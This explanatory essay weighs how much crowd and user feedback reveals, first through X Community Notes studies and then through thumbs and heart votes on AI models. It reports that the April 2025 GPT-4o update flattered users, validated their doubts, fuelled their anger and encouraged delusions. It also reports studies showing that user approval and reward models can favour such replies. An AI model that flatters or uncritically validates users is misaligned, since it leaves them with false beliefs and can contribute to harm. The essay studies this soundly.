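| Situation | Misleading posts by A and B | Flags on misleading posts | Flags on accurate posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misleads more often | 400 and 200 | 200 and 100 | 0 and 0 |
| Volunteers search A's posts harder | 300 and 300 | 200 and 100 | 0 and 0 |
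| Volunteers also flag accurate posts by A | 200 and 200 | 100 and 100 | 100 and 0 |

If volunteers were flagging accurate posts by A, fact-checking the flagged posts would reveal it, because half of the flags on A's posts would be wrong. It wouldn't show whether A misleads more often or volunteers search A's posts harder, because every flag is right in both cases. Fact-checking the posts nobody flagged would settle this. Volunteers would have missed 200 misleading posts by A and 100 by B if A misleads more often, but 100 by A and 200 by B if they search A's posts harder.

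To count misses, researchers can fact-check a random sample of all posts, flagged or not. They can also show everyone the same posts, after checking which are false. If the parties don't publish equally often, researchers need to know how many posts each one published, and ideally how many people saw them.

### Biased flaggers, mostly accurate flags

Twitter began testing Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022) summarises a study of it by Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand. Among the volunteers, Democrats were three times as likely to fact-check a Republican's tweet as a Democrat's, and Republicans were 1.5 times as likely to fact-check a Democrat's tweet as a Republican's. Volunteers also rated each other's notes. Democrats found 83.1% of notes by Democrats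 helpful, compared with 43.3% of those by Republicans. Republicans found 87.1% of notes by Republicans helpful, compared with 25.9% of those by Democrats.

Partisanship predicted Birdwatch volunteers' judgments better than the content of the tweets did. According to *Researchers Explore Partisanship in Twitter Crowdsourced Fact-Checking Program Birdwatch* (Hendrix, 2022), the pattern seemed to hold even for tweets that weren't political.

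Yet most of the flags seem to have been right. Professional fact-checkers examined 57 of the flagged tweets, and 86% were rated misleading by at least one checker. This standard is lenient, since a tweet counted even if the other checkers disagreed. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 75% to 93%.

These findings are compatible because bias can affect which tweets people examine without affecting what they conclude. A Democrat who reads only Republicans' tweets, for example, can still flag only the false ones. Rand suggested that the system could work well if each side mostly flagged the other's falsehoods. That requires enough active volunteers on both sides. If one side has few, many of its opponents' false tweets will go unflagged, and a check of flagged tweets won't reveal this.

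### An experiment that could count misses

In a later experiment, described in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, Martel, Allen, Rand and colleagues showed 2,380 Americans the same feed of 80 headlines and asked them to flag any that were false or misleading and explain why. Twenty headlines were about entertainment. The other 60 were split evenly between true and false, and between favouring Democrats and favouring Republicans.

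A headline's accuracy affected flagging much more than the party it favoured did. Among headlines that favoured the other party, the odds of a flag were nearly five times as high for false headlines as for true ones. Among false headlines, the odds were only about 26% higher if the headline favoured the other party.

The researchers also measured each person's political motivation by combining dislike of the other party, strength of views and political knowledge. The table compares the more motivated half with the less motivated half. The last three rows are calculated from the published counts.

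| | Less motivated half | More motivated half |
|---|---|---|
| Total flags | 5,305 | 10,259 |
| Share of flags on false headlines | 61.5% | 77% |
| Share of false headlines flagged | 9% | 22% |
| Share of true and entertainment headlines flagged | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 2.7 | 5.6 |

The more motivated half directed a larger share of their flags at the other party than the less motivated half did, but each of their flags was also about twice as strong an indication that a headline was false. The pattern was similar when the researchers looked only at dislike of the other party, so political knowledge alone doesn't explain it. Discarding flags from strong partisans would therefore have removed most of the useful ones.

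Participants in the experiment also left most of the false headlines unflagged. Even the more motivated half flagged fewer than a quarter of them, and 31% of all participants flagged nothing.

Democrats and Republicans flagged about equally often overall. Republicans directed a smaller share of their flags at the other party than Democrats did, but a larger share of Republicans' flags were wrong. These results may not carry over to a real platform, because the researchers asked participants to help social media companies find falsehoods, which probably made participants try harder to be accurate.

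The researchers therefore also examined flags from Birdwatch's first months. Two fact-checkers judged 461 flagged tweets and agreed with 79.4% of the flags. The sample included every tweet with at least three flags, so accuracy may be lower for a typical flag. About 83% of the flags were on tweets that favoured the party opposing the volunteer's own. The fact-checkers agreed with about 81% of those flags and 71% of the flags on tweets that favoured the volunteer's party. More extreme volunteers flagged more tweets, but their flags were not clearly more or less accurate.

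### Do Republicans mislead more often?

X displays a note only if it passes the bridging rule, which requires approval from people who usually disagree. This makes it harder for biased flaggers to create a difference between parties in which posts get notes. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) used the rule to compare the parties in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examining 218,382 notes that volunteers proposed on English-language posts between January 2023 and June 2024.

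| | Posts by Democrats | Posts by Republicans | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 39.95% | 60.05% | 1.5 |
| Share of those notes rated helpful | 6.78% | 10.41% | 1.5 |
| Notes rated helpful | 5,911 | 13,658 | 2.3 |

Volunteers proposed about 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts, and those notes were about 1.5 times as likely to be approved. Together, these differences produce the ratio of 2.3. The gap was widest for health, where Republicans wrote 81.9% of the posts with helpful notes, and narrowest for the economy, at 63.7%.

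If Republicans posted more, they would attract more notes without being any less accurate. The researchers checked this with a random sample of 474,394 English-language tweets. Democrats still posted more, although Republicans' share had grown considerably since Elon Musk bought Twitter. The check did not measure how many people saw the posts. A widely read post has more chances to attract a note, so Republicans could have received more notes if their posts reached larger audiences.

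Volunteers might also include more Democrats than Republicans. Renault and colleagues reply that a bridging rule should shrink any imbalance this creates, but Republicans' posts received 60% of proposed notes and 70% of those rated helpful. This is good evidence that volunteers were not just flagging Republicans on weaker grounds. The Birdwatch ratings strengthen it, because Republicans approved of Democrats' notes less often than Democrats approved of Republicans' notes. If that pattern continued, it was harder for notes on Republicans' posts to get cross-party approval.

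But a bridging rule can only remove bad notes, not supply ones that nobody wrote. If Democratic volunteers searched harder, they could have found more misleading posts by Republicans and written only notes that deserved approval. In that case, one might expect notes on Republicans' posts to succeed about as often as other notes, or less often as volunteers moved on to less obvious errors. Their higher success rate counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because many notes on Democrats' posts may have failed for being political rebuttals. Volunteers proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's tweets, for example, and only 13 achieved helpful status.

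### The critics' objections

An opinion piece on the website Science 2.0 argues that the study by Renault and colleagues shows only whose misleading posts get caught, and that Democrats request twice as many Community Notes as Republicans do. But X only began letting ordinary users request notes in July 2024, after the period the study covers, so requests can't explain its result.

Later data on requests also differ from the earlier data. In *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) inferred the politics of people whose posts attracted requests and notes. The table shows the percentage of these posts from right-leaning accounts.

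| Country | Posts with requests for a note | Posts with a proposed note | Posts with a helpful note |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42% | 58% | 69% |
| United Kingdom | 41% | 57% | 63% |
| Canada | 48% | 57% | 65% |
| France | 35% | 53% | 59% |
| Spain | 37% | 45% | 53% |
| Japan | 54% | 54% | 59% |

In the United States, counting requests would suggest that left-leaning accounts were the bigger problem, while counting helpful notes would suggest the opposite. Requests are easier to make than notes and don't need approval from opponents, so they probably reveal more about who objects. In all six countries, the right-leaning share was higher among helpful notes than among proposed notes.

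These figures include only posts that still existed when the researchers collected them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti warn that left-leaning users may be more likely to delete a post after it gets a helpful note, which would make the right-leaning share look too large.

The choices of note writers seem to explain only a small part of the gap. *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 98,685 posts with at least five requests each and used GPT-4.1 to estimate how misleading each post was. The most right-leaning authors had about 11% higher odds of receiving a note than the most left-leaning ones, after adjusting for this estimate and other features, including how much misinformation authors were exposed to from politicians they followed. Since that exposure is related to party, adjusting for it may hide some of the difference.

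Evidence that doesn't depend on flags is consistent with the helpful notes. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* measured how often American politicians linked to untrustworthy websites. By one database's ratings, these sites accounted for 5.9% of Republicans' links in 2016–18 and 11.3% in 2020–22, but less than 1% of Democrats' links in both periods. The measure relies on someone's judgment of which websites are trustworthy, and politicians may not resemble ordinary users.

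The evidence suggests that Republicans shared misleading posts more often in these years, and that some of the gap in flags came from who was checking posts. The ratio of 2.3 is therefore not an estimate of how much more often Republicans shared such posts.

A helpful note establishes that a post is misleading, but not that anyone was worse off for believing it. The researchers' press release, *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often* (2025), gives the example of a note correcting a false claim that a video game would come out the following week. Science 2.0 asks why anyone should care about such errors, which is a fair objection if the aim is to find harm.

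### The notes that never appear

Requiring agreement between opponents makes the notes X shows more trustworthy, but most notes are never shown. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed 1.88 million notes from around the world. Of those arguing that a post was misleading, X showed about 12%, volunteers agreed that another 3% were unhelpful, and 85% stayed unresolved.

An unresolved note isn't necessarily divisive, because many notes never get enough ratings for a full evaluation (R Street, 2026). Of the human-written notes that did, 68.5% succeeded, so a shortage of raters may keep many good notes from view.

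Disagreement does seem to matter on political subjects, however. These are the success rates for American notes:

| Subject of the note | Share that achieved helpful status |
|---|---|
| Israel–Palestine conflict | 5.5% |
| Presidential candidates and political parties | 6.0% |
| Russia–Ukraine war | 11.7% |
| Scams, fraud and impersonation | 39.0% |

People who disagree about politics can agree that a post is fraudulent, because people rarely defend scams on partisan grounds. By design, the rule works least well where opinion is most divided. Some of the unsuccessful political notes were probably wrong or unnecessary, so the low success rates don't by themselves show that the rule suppressed accurate notes.

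In *The trust-consensus paradox*, De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) reviewed the 25 notes about the 2024 American elections that had the most votes. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards. X had published only two. The researchers work for ISD, an organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. The sample is small and the judgments are ISD's own, but the unpublished notes included corrections of the false claim that the 2020 election was stolen.

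The absence of a note is therefore very weak evidence that a political post is accurate. Suppose X shows notes on 6% of misleading political posts and 0.5% of accurate ones. A visible note would multiply the odds that a post is misleading by 12, but the absence of a note would barely lower them, multiplying them by 0.94.

Coverage may also be shrinking. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, found heavy turnover among volunteer note writers. Those whose notes never appear are less likely to continue, so a strict rule can gradually leave fewer people willing to object.

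### How long agreement takes

De la Fuente and colleagues found a median delay of 15.6 hours between a misleading post and its visible note. Most people see a post in its first hours, so a typical note appears after much of the audience has already seen the post.

The need for agreement probably causes less than half of this delay. In early 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that successful notes took a median of 4 hours 47 minutes from submission to reach helpful status, and 15 hours 17 minutes from the original post. Subtracting one median from the other doesn't give the exact wait before submission, but much of the delay seems to come before anyone submits the successful note.

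Notes are also missing for a mixture of reasons during emergencies. De la Fuente and colleagues took 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which had over 111 million views in total. Only 10% had a visible note, after a median of 46 hours. About 45% had a proposed note that hadn't received enough helpful ratings, and the rest had none. A looser rule for showing notes might have helped with some of these posts. Of 50 posts with false claims about the man who shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, just over 20% had a visible note, but a looser rule could have done little for the rest because about two-thirds of the 50 had no proposed note.

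### Notes that make replies angrier

A displayed note changes the other objections that a post attracts. *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (Chuai, Lenzini and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,225,260 replies to 1,841 posts, comparing replies written before X displayed a note with those written after. Moral outrage in the replies rose by 16.0%, anger by 13.2% and disgust by 4.7%. The increases were larger for political posts.

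Outrage increased even though the post had not changed and was probably doing less harm now that readers had a correction. Some people may have been angry about the note, but the researchers' manual check suggested that replies mostly concerned the post or its author.

The angry replies may be better informed than earlier ones, since their writers have just learned that the post is misleading. But they add little to what the note already established, so an investigator who treated the two as separate evidence would count the same judgment twice.

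### When followers vote a note down

Volunteers can keep rating a note after it appears, and X hides it if the ratings no longer meet the threshold. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that 30.2% of 43,782 displayed notes later disappeared. Notes on health, on politics, and on posts by authors with many followers were more likely to disappear. Notes on left-leaning authors' posts also disappeared more often than notes on right-leaning authors' posts. This difference could explain part of the party gap in any count of notes still on display.

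Ratings increased sharply when a note appeared. Volunteers who had usually agreed with its writer became more supportive, and those who had usually disagreed became more negative. When the researchers reran X's algorithm without the later ratings from habitual opponents, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose substantially. They conclude that polarised rating, more than poor quality, made notes disappear. The rerun alone doesn't show this, because removing a note's likely critics would usually raise its score even if the critics were right. Opponents also marked down notes that cited high-quality websites, which is better support for the conclusion.

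Some of these negative ratings come from organised campaigns. De la Fuente and colleagues describe an influencer with more than 100,000 followers who claimed that Hurricane Milton was a "manufactured weather event". X displayed a note correcting the claim after enough people with different views had found it helpful. The influencer then urged followers to vote the note down. Within an hour it received a surge of unhelpful ratings, and X's system removed it. Those ratings reflected the influencer's reach and the followers' loyalty rather than a flaw in the note.

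It is harder to tell how often such appeals work. Another influencer, Jackson Hinkle, asked his followers to vote down notes on his posts 24 times in 2024, and half of those posts no longer have a visible note. Only 30.2% of notes disappear overall, but notes on political posts by prominent accounts are especially likely to disappear anyway. De la Fuente and colleagues consider X's safeguards generally effective and found no strong evidence that foreign influence operations had successfully manipulated the ratings.

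A bridging rule protects better against campaigns to promote a note than against campaigns to remove one. Like-minded people can't get a note displayed by themselves, but they can block one that needs their approval. Similarly, if a developer penalised an AI reply only when both political camps objected, neither camp alone could get a harmless reply penalised, but either could protect a harmful one by not objecting.

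## What users' thumbs-down votes reveal and miss in deployed assistants

A thumbs-down in a chat window is private, so the person clicking it has no audience to please or opponent to defeat. This removes many of the distortions of social media, but users can still object only to what they notice. OpenAI saw the effects of this limitation in April 2025.

### Three judgments of one update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the new version was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier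 version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had conflicting evidence before it released the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many versions of the update and A/B tested the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. Users preferred replies from a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off because it too readily validated users and prolonged the conversation.

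| Signal | When it arrived | Judgment of the update | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs votes and other A/B test results | Before release | Better than the alternatives | Released the update |
| A few expert testers | Before release | Slightly off | Overruled them |
| Public complaints | Within days of release | Absurdly flattering | Withdrew the update |

OpenAI and the Times give different accounts of what the experts said. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a chat channel for discussing sycophancy. If the employees are right, the experts had identified the fault and not just sensed that something was wrong. In both accounts, users' approval outweighed the experts' doubts.

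This doesn't show that expert testers are generally more reliable than thumbs votes. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and neither account records how often testers doubted an update that turned out to be fine. If they dislike most updates, their unease about HH was weak evidence. OpenAI has nevertheless decided that such doubts can block a launch even when A/B tests look good. That seems reasonable, since a false alarm usually just delays a launch, while a missed problem can affect hundreds of millions of people.

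Complaints exposed a fault that the A/B test had missed, probably in part because some of the people complaining already knew what a good answer would be. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Someone who asks about a sincere business plan can't easily tell whether such praise is deserved. Users also shared their conversations, which made the praise less impressive because they could see that others had received it too. These complaints were good evidence mainly because anyone could check them by asking a similar question.

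### How the thumbs reward changed the model

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points above the frank one. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, the frank reply wins by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.2 points. Training then rewards flattery, even though the primary signal's scores haven't changed.

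OpenAI's remark that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong can be true even if most flawed replies never get one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies have a serious flaw, and users give a thumbs-down to ten of these and to two good replies. Ten of the 12 votes are then correct, but 90 flawed replies get none. A developer who investigates the 12 votes will find real problems, but training the model to avoid thumbs-down votes will mostly remove the flaws that users notice. If users like some of the other flawed replies, rewarding thumbs-up votes will make those more common.

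OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Because the company made several changes at once, we can't tell from the public record how much each contributed. The Times account is more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This may not be enough, because HH also did well on a longer-term measure, how often users came back.

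### Harm that drew few complaints

The rollback removed the version people were complaining about, but not all of the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which staff called GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG because it was better than earlier versions at maths, science and coding.

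The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Journalists looking for such cases can't establish how common they are, or how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. But the cases suggest that a chatbot can validate dangerous beliefs without annoying the person who holds them.

In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received one of the first warnings about ChatGPT in emails that looked like praise. People wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. A system that counted only complaints would have missed these messages, and OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress at the time.

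### Ratings of potentially harmful Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined the relation between approval and harm on a much larger scale. It looked at *situational disempowerment*. A person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. This definition is close to the idea of harm as a setback to true belief and autonomy.

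A transcript rarely reveals someone's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, which is whether a conversation could distort the person's beliefs, values or actions. For example, an assistant might agree that a user's colleagues are conspiring against them, declare the user's partner "toxic", or write every message the user sends to a romantic interest. Claude models rated each conversation's potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the main classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, though this is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

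The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The most common severe type was potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development.

To study approval, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them. The researchers compared this baseline with the ratings of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. They also looked for *actualized* disempowerment, where the transcript contained signs that the distortion had happened.

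| What the classifier found | Share of thumbs-up votes |
|---|---|
| Potential for distorted beliefs, values or actions | Above baseline for all three |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above baseline |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgment at odds with their own values | Well below baseline |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Well below baseline |

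Sharma and colleagues suggest that distorted beliefs can go unnoticed, whereas the signs of distorted values and actions often include regret. People who adopted false beliefs sometimes acted on them, for instance by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages, and most still held the beliefs afterwards. By contrast, some people who sent messages drafted by the assistant wrote later that "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their intuition.

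Thumbs-down votes probably track harm that users have recognised. Someone who believes a false accusation against a colleague has no reason to dislike a reply that supports it, and may even be grateful. They might give the reply a thumbs-down a week later, after learning the truth, but they would have to go back to the conversation to do so. Their vote, like the judgment of a rater who sees only part of what an AI agent did, depends on what they know at the time.

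### How strong the evidence is

The low ratings for regretted actions are weaker support for this inference than they appear, because the classifier identified these cases by users' expressions of regret. It was therefore partly selecting conversations in which users had already said they were unhappy. It would mostly miss people who acted against their values without regretting it, or who never told the assistant. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative because users did not have to express approval or disapproval to be included.

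But the classifier couldn't always distinguish false beliefs from true ones. Potentially distorted beliefs were most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling, and the classifier had only the user's account. For example, some people who concluded that their partner was lying may have been right.

Timing could also explain part of the higher ratings. The share of thumbs-up votes rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and disempowerment potential became more common over the same period. Conversations with such potential therefore came disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall. They could score up to about four points above a single baseline for the whole period even if that potential had no effect on how users voted. Timing could not explain the low ratings of regretted actions.

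The researchers acknowledge other limits. Users chose which conversations to rate, and may have picked the especially helpful or bad ones. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. The results come from one company's assistant, whose users may differ from those of other assistants.

Even if users do prefer conversations with potential for distortion, a single vote is weak evidence of that potential. If users gave a thumbs-up to 83% of these conversations, a thumbs-down would multiply the odds of such potential by 17/20.2, or about 0.84, and a thumbs-up would multiply them by only 1.04. A developer couldn't use the votes to find these conversations, but training on the votes could still amplify the slight preference.

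Sharma and colleagues also found that conversations about a high-risk subject tended to have more disempowerment potential in months when the subject was more popular. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and psychology. This is consistent with users liking such conversations, but any two quantities that rise steadily over 14 months will be strongly correlated, even if neither affects the other.

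### Whether a standard reward model favours such replies

Developers usually don't train on raw thumbs votes alone, so the researchers tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They did this in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that ended with an opportunity for a disempowering reply, such as a user asking the assistant to make a decision for them.
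2. The researchers kept the 360 that most often led another model, which they had instructed to be disempowering, to give such a reply.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of the 360 prompts, without those instructions, and a grader labelled each reply.
4. The researchers selected the reply that the reward model scored highest from groups of up to 32.

The frequency of disempowering replies changed little as the groups grew. The reward model's scores did not show the preference for these replies that appeared in users' ratings, but they didn't correct the behaviour either.

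The result depends on what counts as disempowering. In one example, a tired user who hasn't eaten asks the assistant to "just decide for me" whether to keep working. One reply tells the user to stop and eat immediately, and scores 0.838. The other also recommends eating, but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks which option sounds more doable. It scores −0.139. On the Bradley–Terry scale, this gap would mean preferring the first reply about 73% of the time. The grader labelled that reply disempowering, but many people would think it did what the user had sensibly asked for.

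The researchers warn that their grader was noisy and sometimes treated replies with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". The prompts were also artificial, and picking the best of 32 replies is a fairly mild form of optimisation. A reward model that looks neutral in this test could still push a model in one direction during longer training.

### Experiments on flattering answers

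Experiments that assign people to different assistants can test whether sycophancy itself makes people approve of a reply, which observational ratings can't show. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, for both imagined and real quarrels. They also had more trust in the sycophantic model's competence and integrity. Their trust in its integrity is a particularly poor guide, since the model was more willing to tell them they were right whether or not they were.

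Naveed and Fain found that instructing a model to be more sycophantic did not raise its satisfaction ratings. Their accuracy-focused assistant averaged 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the uninstructed model. The uninstructed model was already quite agreeable, siding with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on one benchmark where 50% would be neutral. So people may mainly penalise an assistant that challenges them, rather than reward every extra compliment. The experiment varied warmth along with agreement, so we can't tell which of the two people wanted.

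*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* found that people who chose to continue with the challenging assistant were more likely than those who chose the sycophantic one to say their chosen assistant gave the most objective advice. Some users evidently recognise and value frankness, but they were a minority, so a launch decision based on the majority's choice would have favoured the sycophantic assistant.

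*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) helps explain which kinds of sycophancy people dislike. It compares people's ratings of chatbots on three aspects of sycophancy with how much people trusted the chatbots.

| Aspect of sycophancy | Correlation with trust in two studies |
|---|---|
| Obsequiousness, or fawning | −0.26 and −0.34 |
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01 and 0.02 |
| Excitement | 0.24 and 0.25 |

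People trusted a chatbot less if they found it fawning, but uncritical agreement made no difference to their trust. They did notice the agreement, and rated chatbots designed to be sycophantic as much more uncritical. Disapproval can therefore miss the aspect of sycophancy most likely to leave a false belief in place. This may also help explain the events of April 2025. HH's extravagant praise was obvious enough to provoke complaints, but a version that praised less and still agreed too readily could pass without much objection.

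Other evidence suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker in ordinary data than in these experiments. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large collections of human preferences, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and many of the largest differences occurred where agreement was appropriate. A user who approves of a reply that agrees with them may have made a valid claim. The imagined quarrels in Cheng and colleagues' study, where the writer was probably at fault, represent only conversations in which agreement would be a mistake.

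### The protests over GPT-4o's removal

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users, with no transition period. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GPT-5 as less validating and more willing to push back against delusional thinking. Within hours, users who wanted GPT-4o back complained loudly, many of them under the hashtag #keep4o.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user had relied on it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal "a huge blow". Others said GPT-5 was less creative, or objected to losing the choice of model. A Reddit user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression,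 in a post that received 10,000 upvotes and was quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

Lai argues that taking away users' choice turned individual grievances into a collective protest about rights. Posts that described the change in more coercive terms tended to use more of this protest language, but the study identified both through keywords. It can't show that losing the choice caused people to protest, because people who were already angry may have described the change more harshly.

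The number of posts also overstates the number of protesters. The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, while ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified about 57,400 posts from the movement and found that 11% were mainly about the campaign itself. Such posts can keep a protest visible without adding evidence about how the change affected people.

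OpenAI quickly reversed its removal of GPT-4o. Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much people cared about some of the model's qualities, according to TechRadar's *So many ChatGPT users have said they're missing the older GPT-4o model*. Within days he promised to restore it for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could select it again. Altman also said there would be "plenty of notice" before any future removal (Willison, 2025).

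### Why the protests did not settle whether GPT-4o was harmful

The protests are good evidence that removing GPT-4o hurt some people, whether or not the model was good for them. Those who had built their work around it lost time and income, and some who had used it for companionship were distressed. One user quoted in Fortune (2025) felt the change as a loss of "stability, solace, and love". Many had also paid for the service and could no longer choose how to use it.

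The protests are weak evidence of whether GPT-4o was good for the users who wanted it back. Someone it had helped through depression would want it back, but so would someone whose delusions it had encouraged. If both are about equally likely to protest, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o may be a warning sign, as some people think, but people also grow attached to good doctors and teachers and protest when they lose them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who argued that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which would make their protest a sign of danger. The paper adds that no published study had yet measured the users' central claim, that GPT-4o's successors were cold.

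Evidence from outside the protests generally favoured GPT-5. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. A laboratory at MIT also found that it handled simulated mental health crises significantly better. But these tests didn't cover all the ways a model can affect people, such as whether users who lost GPT-4o became lonelier or found other support.

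OpenAI also had a commercial reason to respond to users' disapproval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. By then, users could choose between personalities, including a "friendly" one.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the removal. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored the model earlier because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative work and preferred its style. Users protested again. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), the company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure understates how many people might have preferred the model, since only paying users had regained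 access in August. With 800 million weekly users, 0.1% would be about 800,000 people.

A gradual change would have produced better evidence than the protests or the usage figures. If OpenAI had moved a random half of GPT-4o's users to GPT-5 first, it could have compared the two groups' wellbeing, work and rates of crisis over several months. Because chance alone would have decided who kept the old model, the comparison could have revealed benefits and harms that users had not noticed.

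## What happens when models are trained on user reactions

OpenAI made several changes at once in the GPT-4o update, so it is hard to tell how much of the flattery came from rewarding thumbs votes. In a cleaner experiment at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*) trained three versions of the company's assistant that differed only in the weight given to user reactions, then tested them on real users.

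### Rewarding hearts

People who use Meta AI can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. Han and colleagues compared how hearts and thumbs votes were related to whether new users were still active in their second week. When a user's rate of giving hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. Han and colleagues chose hearts because of this link, and because hearts were clearly positive and common enough to use. But people may keep using a product that is bad for them. The flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, brought users back more often.

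The researchers then trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart. Only about 0.1% of replies get one, so they raised the share to 10% in a training set of a million examples. They treated every other reply as a negative example, whether the user had disliked it, liked it without reacting or never finished reading it. The reward model therefore couldn't learn to distinguish disapproval from the absence of a reaction.

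The reward model predicted hearts well. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the assistant correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts. But it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal. Filtering the data barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to counteract this bias.

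| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts (helpfulness 0.7 and safety 0.3 throughout) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million user prompts. Because hearts are rare, the 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The 9.7% increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

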